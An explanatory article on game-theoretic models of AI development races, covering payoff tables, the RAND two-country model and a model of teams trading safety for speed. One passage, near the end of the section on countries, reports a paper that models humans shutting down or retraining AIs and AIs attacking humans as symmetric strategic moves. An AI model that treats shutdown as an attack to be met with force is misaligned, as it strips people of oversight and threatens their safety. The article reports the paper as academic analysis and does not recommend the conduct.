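# Game Theory and AI Risk: What Equilibrium Models of Developers and Adversaries Can and Cannot Show

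## What a game model is and how it yields a risk

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists use it to analyse price wars, arms races and bargaining. Researchers on AI risk use it to ask why companies or countries might build dangerous systems faster than any of them would like. A game model consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The modeller has to assume the payoffs because nobody can observe them. The modeller then works out which choices the players will settle on, makes a further assumption about how those choices affect safety, and calculates a probability of disaster. How much to trust that probability depends on each of these steps.

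The central concept comes from Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied this kind of reasoning to promises and threats. The earlier models closest to AI race models are the patent-race models of the late 1970s and 1980s, in which firms compete to invent something first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces patent-race models from Loury's 1979 model onwards and adds a disaster that ends every firm's profits.

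### Two firms, three games

Suppose two AI firms, A and B, must each decide whether to pause work on their most capable systems or race to develop them at full speed. Neither firm sees the other's decision before making its own. The example leaves out pacing, a middle course in which a firm advances no faster than its safety work does. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
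|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma.

Checking each cell gives the same result. If both firms pause, either gains 2 by switching to racing. If only one races, the other gains 1 by joining in. If both race, a firm that switches to pausing alone loses 1, so neither switches. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and mutual racing is the only one here. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at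 the same moment.

The payoff for racing alone might be 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a lead over a paused rival brings little money and considerable danger.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both firms prefer mutual pausing. A game with several equilibria is a coordination game, and a stag hunt is the kind in which the players reach the better equilibrium only if each expects the other to. If B pauses with probability q, A gets an average of 3q from pausing and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing, so pausing is better for A when q exceeds one half.

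The third game uses the first table with its two lowest payoffs swapped, so the worst outcome for each firm is that both race.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm wants to race if the other pauses (5 against 3) and to pause if the other races (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one firm races and the other pauses, and the table does not determine which firm races. A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which each firm chooses at random with set probabilities. If B pauses with probability q, A gets 1 + 2q on average by pausing and 5q by racing. These are equal at q = 1/3, so if each firm races with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing its odds. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. He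 also noted that different equilibria of one game can give the players different payoffs, as they do here.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios in game form, uses all three tables. It pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and brinkmanship with chicken. Executives' statements do not settle which table fits AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when asked if he would call for a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. Taken literally, that is a stag-hunt player's answer, since in a prisoner's dilemma a firm that was sure its rival would pause would still race. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answer, either because it honestly favours a pause that binds everyone or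 because it would profit if a rival believed its promise.

Small changes in the payoffs can turn one game into another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for holding back together, 2 each for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that winning may not bring domination over the losers. In a later table they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races, so a player who fears that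 the other side will race would still race. They warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, but racing alone and holding back together are now tied, so a small change in either payoff changes the order. With 2.9 for racing alone the game would be a stag hunt, and with 3.1 it would be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Moves in sequence, commitments and common knowledge

In the tables, each firm chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that in the chicken game A moves first and B sees what A did. B might announce in advance that it will race whatever A does. If A believes this, A pauses and gets 1, while B races and gets 5. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But B's threat isn't credible, because once A has raced, B gets 1 by pausing and 0 by racing, so it pauses. A can foresee this and race. This reasoning, from the last move back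 to the first, is called backward induction. It leaves only the equilibria in which every threat and promise would still be worth carrying out when the time came, called subgame-perfect equilibria. This version of chicken has only one, in which A races and B pauses.

The same method shows what happens if A pauses first and B can see it. In the stag hunt, B pauses too, so A gets 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races to get 5, which leaves A with 0, so A does better not to pause. A prior agreement would not help, because nothing makes B keep it once A has paused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls such promises "cheap talk", the standard term.

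A commitment is a step that binds a player's later choice and that others can see before they choose. If each firm in the prisoner's dilemma deposits a bond worth 3 with a regulator, who keeps it if the firm races, then a firm gets 5 − 3 = 2 from racing alone and 1 − 3 = −2 if both race. Each firm therefore prefers to pause whatever its rival does. If only A deposits a bond, A pauses, B races, and A gets 0. Commitments can also favour racing. In chicken, if a firm visibly locks itself into racing by signing contracts it cannot cancel, its rival's best response is to pause.

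This reasoning depends on assumptions about what the firms know of each other. Suppose that both firms have stag-hunt payoffs and that each has learned this privately. A would like to pause, but may suspect that B still takes A for a racer and will race in self-defence. To remove that suspicion, the payoffs must be common knowledge, meaning that both firms know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. A joint public statement of the test results behind those payoffs could achieve this where two confidential reports could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows that backward induction requires similar knowledge, and more of it as the game gets longer. In a two-move game, the first player needs to know that the second is rational and understands the payoffs, while in a four-move game it also needs to know what the second player knows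 about it, several layers deep.

### From choices to a probability of disaster

None of the three tables contains a probability of the disaster that the models are about. To get one, the modeller adds a rule that assigns a probability of disaster to each combination of choices. In an invented example, the risk is zero if both firms pause, 5% if one races and 20% if both race. If the payoffs already include each firm's own fear of the disaster, the results are as follows.

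| Game | Equilibrium | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both race | 20% |
| Stag hunt | Both pause | 0% |
| Stag hunt | Both race | 20% |
| Stag hunt | Each races with probability 1/2 | 7.5% |
| Chicken | One races, one pauses | 5% |
| Chicken | Each races with probability 2/3 | 11.1% |

The last figure comes from a 4/9 chance that both race and a 4/9 chance that exactly one does: 4/9 × 20% + 4/9 × 5% = 11.1%. Under the same rule, the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on the choice of payoffs and equilibrium.

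The rule that assigns a risk to each outcome matters just as much. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger, so a second firm close behind adds no risk. A similar rule, which sets the risk at 20% whenever anyone races, raises the two chicken results to 20% and 17.8%. Fudenberg and Koh's own rule uses a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 2% a year would give a risk of about 9.6% over five years.

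The rule also affects the payoffs, because a player who expects disaster from racing values racing less. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this link explicit for two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. A pausing state can still win, though more slowly. Disaster follows with probability 15% if the winner raced, and never if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by C.

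Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. By their formulas, racing against a pausing rival then lifts a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Pausing brings an expected payoff of 0.5 and racing brings 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so racing pays only while C is below about 1.6. Against a racing rival the same comparison gives about 8.9. The game therefore changes twice as C rises:

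- Below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt and may do either.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

This improves on a table of assumed numbers because a reader can see which belief about C leads to which game. But the 15% is an input that Roussel and colleagues chose from surveys of experts, and no equilibrium of the model can give a higher probability of disaster than that.

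*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar reversal. In each round of its race game, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. These payoffs alone create no dilemma, because unsafe play is better for each player individually and for both together. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk, and mutual safety becomes the better outcome over the whole race only if that risk can exceed about 13%. Identifying the game therefore requires knowing the risk rule as well as the round payoffs.

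### Three uses of a model

The least demanding use of a game model is to show that a mechanism is possible. The first table proves that two firms can both race without malice or miscalculation, even though both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. One consistent set of payoffs is enough to prove this, but finding out whether real firms have those payoffs requires measurement.

A model can also show the direction of an effect. A comparative static describes how the equilibrium moves when one assumption changes. If the payoff for racing alone in chicken rises from 5 to 7, each firm's probability of racing in the mixed equilibrium rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and the probability of disaster under the original rule rises from 11.1% to 14.4%. But if the firms are in an equilibrium where one races and the other gives way, the risk stays at 5%. A predicted direction deserves confidence to the extent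 that it holds when other assumptions change, such as which equilibrium the firms are in.

The most demanding use of a game model is to produce a number, such as the 20% above. The payoffs and the risk rule must then be right in size as well as in order, and the players must play the equilibrium, which people often don't do. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Holt and Roth report that players often managed some cooperation in that experiment and in many since. Holt and Roth still find the equilibrium useful in such cases, because it identifies where cooperation will be hard to maintain. That defence supports using a model to expose a mechanism, but not to produce a figure like 20%.

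## Two countries choose whether to accelerate

The payoffs in the three tables above were assumed, not derived, so a reader who doubts them has little specific to dispute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), builds each payoff from four quantities, so that people who disagree about the game can say which quantity they disagree about.

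Their players are two countries with identical prospects, and the case they have in mind is the United States and China. Each country chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one, which gains speed by moving resources away from risk mitigation. They choose once, at the same moment. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI, so the baseline programme is closer to pacing than to a pause. The payoffs follow three rules:

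- The country that develops AGI first gets A. The other gets B, which is what it gains from adopting AGI that its rival has built.
- If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country is still first with probability x, which is below one half.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

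### The dividing line

If both countries stay at baseline, each can expect the average of A and B, written M here. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The increase is 0.5 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the country gains

d = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

before counting the cost. Its rival loses the same amount. In the table, Country 1's payoff comes first.

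| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | M, M | M − d − c, M + d − c |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | M + d − c, M − d − c | M − c, M − c |

If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 loses c whatever it does, so it gains d by accelerating too. If Country 2 stays at baseline, Country 1 gains d but loses c by accelerating, a net change of d − c. If d exceeds c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds d, each country prefers to match the other, and the game is a stag hunt.

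Abraham and colleagues leave the quantities as symbols. With the invented values A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, we get M = 70 and d = 0.2 × 60 = 12. Country 1's payoffs at two levels of c are then as follows.

| Outcome | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Country 1 accelerates alone | 72 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |
| Country 2 accelerates alone | 48 | 38 |

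A country that is sure its rival will not accelerate still gains 2 by accelerating at c = 10, but would lose 8 at c = 20. Policy can also lower d. If an agreement to share the benefits of AGI raised B from 40 to 60, d would fall to 8, and the prisoner's dilemma at c = 10 would become a stag hunt.

### How sure a country has to be of its rival

In the stag hunt, the payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before restraint becomes its better choice. The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is not in Abraham and colleagues' report.

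Suppose Country 1 thinks its rival will stay at baseline with probability q. Accelerating instead of staying at baseline changes Country 1's payoff by d − c if the rival stays at baseline and by d if the rival accelerates, for an average of d − qc. Staying at baseline is therefore better only if q exceeds d/c. With d = 12 and c = 20, the threshold is 0.6. A country that thinks its rival has a 55% chance of staying at baseline does better on average by accelerating, although both countries would get 70 from mutual restraint and only 50 from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, d/c is above 1, so accelerating is better whatever the value of q.

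Economists call one equilibrium of a game like this risk-dominant if its choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Racing is risk-dominant here when d/c is above one half, that is, when c is below 2d. With d = 12 there are three ranges:

- Below c = 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- From 12 to 24, it is a stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant.
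- Above 24, it is a stag hunt in which restraint is risk-dominant.

Risk dominance shows which choice is safer for a country with no information about its rival, though it doesn't prove that players will choose that equilibrium. In the middle range, the safer choice is to race. If a government raised c from 10 to 20, perhaps by persuading both sides of the danger, the game would change, but neither side would yet have enough reason to hold back.

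Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Even at c = 1,000, a country certain that its rival was accelerating would accelerate too. This odd result comes from the rule that both countries lose c if either accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, described above, the danger comes only from the winner's programme. Under that rule, a country facing an accelerating rival has a reason to stay careful, because it might win and so avoid the loss. With the same values of A, B and x, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 17, and a stag hunt from there to 40. Above 40, each country holds back whatever the other does. But at c = 20 this rule makes restraint harder. The trust required rises from 0.6 to 0.75, because a country that accelerates alone now has a 30% chance of avoiding the loss.

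The treatment of chicken depends on the same rule. Abraham and colleagues dismiss that game as unrealistic because, with their payoffs, it would require a negative c, meaning that acceleration benefits both countries. But they also concede that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Suppose acceleration by one country lowers both countries' payoffs by 10, and acceleration by both lowers them by 25. A country still gets 72 by accelerating alone, compared with 70 if neither accelerates. If its rival accelerates, however, it gets 45 by accelerating too and 48 by holding back. The game is then chicken, even though acceleration harms both countries and the prize is unchanged.

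### Repeating the choice until AGI arrives

Countries revise their programmes as they go, and repetition can make cooperation possible where a single choice does not. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, backward induction rules out cooperation, because neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round. If nobody knows when the game will end, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it, by threatening to punish whoever departs from that outcome.

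Abraham and colleagues point out that this theorem fits AGI badly because AGI arrives only once. A country that cheats and wins in the same round never faces the punishment. In each round of their repeated model, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect interim returns and choose again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the payoffs above apply. Each country's interim return is C if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone receives F.

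They test a strategy known as the grim trigger. Both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Rearranged, their condition for this to deter cheating is

c + [p/(1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)d + p(F − D).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds before AGI arrives. The left side of the condition is what a country loses if racing becomes permanent, and the right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats. If p is zero, AGI arrives at once and the condition reduces to c > d, the threshold in the one-shot game.

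When c = 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once. With all interim returns set to zero, a country that cheats gets 72 if AGI arrives in that round and 60 otherwise, because racing follows. Keeping the agreement is worth 70. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement if p, the chance that AGI has not arrived before the rival responds, is above 1/6. This condition is easy to meet while AGI is some way off, but harder if the rival is slow to notice cheating. For example, if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round and the rival detects cheating after two rounds, there is a 1/4 chance that AGI has not yet arrived, and the agreement holds. If detection takes three rounds, the chance falls to 1/8 and cheating becomes the better choice. This supports Abraham and colleagues' recommendation that the United States and China develop ways to verify each other's programmes,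 because the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the rival is likely to detect it in time.

Interim returns can support or undermine cooperation. If AGI is distant, they outweigh everything else, and cooperation lasts only if C exceeds D. It may not, since an accelerated programme costs more but may also bring profitable products to market sooner. Suppose C is 3, D is 5 and p is 0.9, so the countries expect nine interim rounds. Keeping the agreement is then worth 70 + 27 = 97 to each country, while permanent racing, the threatened punishment for breaking it, is worth 60 + 45 = 105, so the threat would not deter either country.

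The model also holds p constant whatever the countries do. Abraham and colleagues note that the chance of AGI may change from round to round as knowledge builds up, but in their equations acceleration affects only who reaches AGI first, not how soon. If cheating also sped up AGI's arrival, AGI would more often arrive before the rival could respond, and the grim trigger would deter less.

### When the countries differ

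Abraham and colleagues list many assumptions that their results may depend on. The two that matter most are that the countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks.

Suppose Country 1 believes that c is 20 and Country 2 believes that it is 10, and each knows what the other thinks. Country 2 then accelerates whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 knows this, so it accelerates too, because it gets 50 from racing and 38 from holding back. One sceptical government is enough to produce a race, however worried the other may be. Merely suspecting that the other government is sceptical can also lead a country to race. With a threshold of 0.6, Country 1 accelerates if it sees more than a 40% chance that its rival is a sceptic. Unequal payoffs can also produce a race. If first place is worth 160 to Country 2 instead of 100, its d rises to 24, which exceeds c even if both governments agree that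 c is 20.

This makes a condition in the report's policy advice harder to meet than it may appear. Abraham and colleagues argue that a common assessment of catastrophic risk could align the two countries' incentives. They believe a shared recognition of danger did the same for nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention. But under their formulas, both governments must reach that assessment, and each must know that the other has.

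Several of their other caveats favour restraint. Following a pioneer may be cheaper and safer than being one. If B exceeded A for that reason, d would be negative and neither country would want to accelerate. Fast development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slowed the leader down, which would raise x towards one half. They also cite evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models while China concentrates on spreading and using them. A country that benefits mainly from adoption has less to lose by being second. Some other caveats have no clear direction. Governments may move in turn instead of simultaneously, which would let one country show restraint first. As in the earlier tables, that helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The model also leaves out other states and the private firms that do most of the development.

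### Which game is the AI race?

Most of the public dispute over this question is about the size of d or the size of c.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a large d in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and thinks a lead of months could be decisive. Second place would then be worth very little. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy, so a country that broke the treaty could expect to win. If he is right, B and x in the RAND model are both close to zero. With A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.1, d rises from 12 to 40. The game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until c passed 40, and racing would stay risk-dominant until c passed 80.

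Aschenbrenner doesn't think c is small. He wants the United States to build a lead so that it can use part of that lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months during an explosive period of AI progress. He considers a two-year lead far safer than a two-month lead. The RAND model can't represent this argument, because its c doesn't depend on the size of the winner's lead. But his plan works only for a country that gets the lead. If both countries race and stay close, they end up in the tight race he considers most dangerous.

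Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue for a small d in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, an article in *Fortune*. They compare the usual picture of the race to two drivers speeding towards a cliff, which is a game of chicken. But they argue that AI is excludable, since a company can deny access to its models, and not strictly rivalrous, since one country's use of a model does not prevent another's. For example, anyone can run the openly licensed models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They conclude that the contest is more like a stag hunt, in which the stag is partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes and partly the gains from commercial development.

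In the RAND model, this claim means that B is close to A. If B were 90, d would be only 2, and any c above 4 would make restraint risk-dominant. The argument is weakest where it infers the payoffs from the technology. Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and a good that everyone can use may still give a large advantage to whoever has it first. Babic and Wong describe trade in current models and chips, while Aschenbrenner focuses on military power, which is always relative to a rival's. Both descriptions could be accurate for different stages of the technology, in which case d would grow as AI approached superintelligence.

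*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, makes the most direct case against the prisoner's dilemma. It accepts that winning is valuable but disputes c. In its model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability P and leaves both sides with a loss of D. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − P)W − PD, which is negative when P exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if the disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

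The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that no agreement could hold unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Under the post's formula, the crossover is 50% or higher only if the disaster is no worse than winning is good. The post adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the companies' own estimates. Those estimates cover only P, but the result also depends on how the people deciding weigh D against W, and they have published no figures for that.

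The post's formula omits the cost of losing, and a footnote correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the same fear raises the amount of trust a stag hunt requires. Let W be 1, D be 9 and P be 20%. If losing costs 1, a side should hold back once it is 44% confident that its rival will. If losing costs 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser permanently, it needs to be 71% confident. Racing is then risk-dominant, even though both sides would prefer a joint pause. Ash's and Aschenbrenner's worries therefore still apply in a stag hunt, as reasons to demand strong verification before holding back. The post acknowledges that "the hard part is verification and assurance".

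A larger prize may also bring greater danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually support racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, partly because it would heighten the risk of war between great powers. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The RAND model treats A and c as independent, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If c rises with A, an enormous prize no longer implies that d exceeds c. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

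All of these models treat a country as one player with one set of payoffs. A 2023 essay in Time objected that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a lot which company wins, while most people have little at stake. A reader's comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point about leaders, who might see rapid progress as their chance to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The people running a country's AI programmes could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if the country as a whole faces a stag hunt.

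*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a game between humans and AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, and for humans attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. Each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein trace to current law, under which AIs are property that their owners may delete at will. They doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would help, since humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage would allow repeated trade, which raises the value of peace. If trade made peace worth 6,000 to each side (an invented figure), the game would become a stag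 hunt, in which each side should hold back if it were more than 50% confident that the other would too. The argument depends on AIs having something to gain from trade and something to lose in a fight. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might have neither, in which case attacking could remain its better choice.

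## Rival teams choose how much safety to give up

In the games above, each player either holds back or races. A developer can also give up safety by degrees, for example by shortening a test or skipping a review, and how much it gives up may depend on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Roussel and colleagues credit it as the first formal model of a race to the bottom on AI safety. In the RAND model, the danger of racing is a fixed loss, but in this model the probability of disaster depends on how much safety the winning team kept.

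There are n teams competing to build the first transformative AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and the teams' capabilities are independent.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
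- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

A team's enmity towards its rivals, e, ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's success is 40% as bad.

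Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 on average, and dropping every precaution seldom changes who wins. At µ = 0.5, even the weakest possible team can beat the strongest if it drops every precaution and the strongest drops none.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

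Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are all in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

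1. The team's score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team was about to lose by less than ε, which has probability ε/µ for any number of teams.
2. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its chance of avoiding disaster is now lower by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

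In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/µ = 1/n and

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, even from full safety, so every team chooses s = 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk is 1/2. Each team's expected payoff is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would fall to 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5% of the time and its payoff would fall to 0.243. Neither change helps the team, although both teams would get 0.5 if they could commit to full safety. The conflict is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

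Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium through a ratchet, each trimming its safety a little in response to the other. In the same example, a team does best with s = 0.82 against a fully safe rival. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, and the next best replies are 0.62 and 0.57. The replies approach 0.5.

Teams stop cutting safety well above zero because a team with no safety wins nothing of value. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about the book's brief summary of the model. If precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take any, even without competition. But a team would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better world to a larger chance of winning a ruined one.

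### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule s(x) that every team follows and under which stronger teams get higher scores. The strongest team then always wins, and a team of capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain and loss as before gives

s(x) = x/k, where k = en − e + 1,

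up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they seldom win, so they seldom bear the extra risk. Averaging over the winner's capability gives the probability of disaster:

- 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k
- kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is k or more

The 2013 report prints the product nµ in the first formula as µn, which a reader could mistake for the power µⁿ in the second formula.

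With two teams and e = 1, k is 2 and a team with capability x chooses safety s = x/2. At µ = 1, the stronger team's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. At µ = 2, the stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk falls to 1/3.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call it Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives way as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that, or full safety if Δ is e or more. (Nash's definition also allows equilibria with a less safe leader, but in these the second team picks a level of safety at which it would rather lose than win.) The probability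 of disaster is

- 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e
- the same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is e or more

For two teams at e = 1, this is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 when µ = 1 and 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 when µ = 2.

Auction theory explains why private and public information give the same risk at µ = 1. At e = 1, a team's payoff is its chance of winning times its safety, and its safety equals its capability minus its score. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction faces the same problem, with capability as the value of the item, the score as the bid, and safety as the winner's profit. The winner pays its own bid when information is private, and what the runner-up would have paid when information is public. By a standard theorem, the two kinds of auction raise the same amount on average. At µ = 2 the risks differ because safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose gap is larger than 1 can't turn the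 excess into more safety.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

### Capability, enmity, numbers and information

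Armstrong and colleagues draw four conclusions from the model. In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), they say the practical value of these conclusions depends on whether they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

**Capability.** The risk falls as µ rises, regardless of what the teams know, because teams gain less from cutting corners when ability decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little to change µ because it depends mainly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

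Lower enmity also reduces the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues show that if every firm pledges to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, the effect in the model is like that of lower enmity.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues also captures the severity of a disaster through enmity, e. It sets disaster at 0 and success at 1, but this fixes only the scale. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, then on the model's scale losing is worth 0.9 and e is 0.1. Persuading teams that a disaster would be terrible therefore has the same effect as making them friendlier. The model can thus represent a disaster that outweighs the value of winning, although Roussel and colleagues say that theirs differs from it in allowing this.

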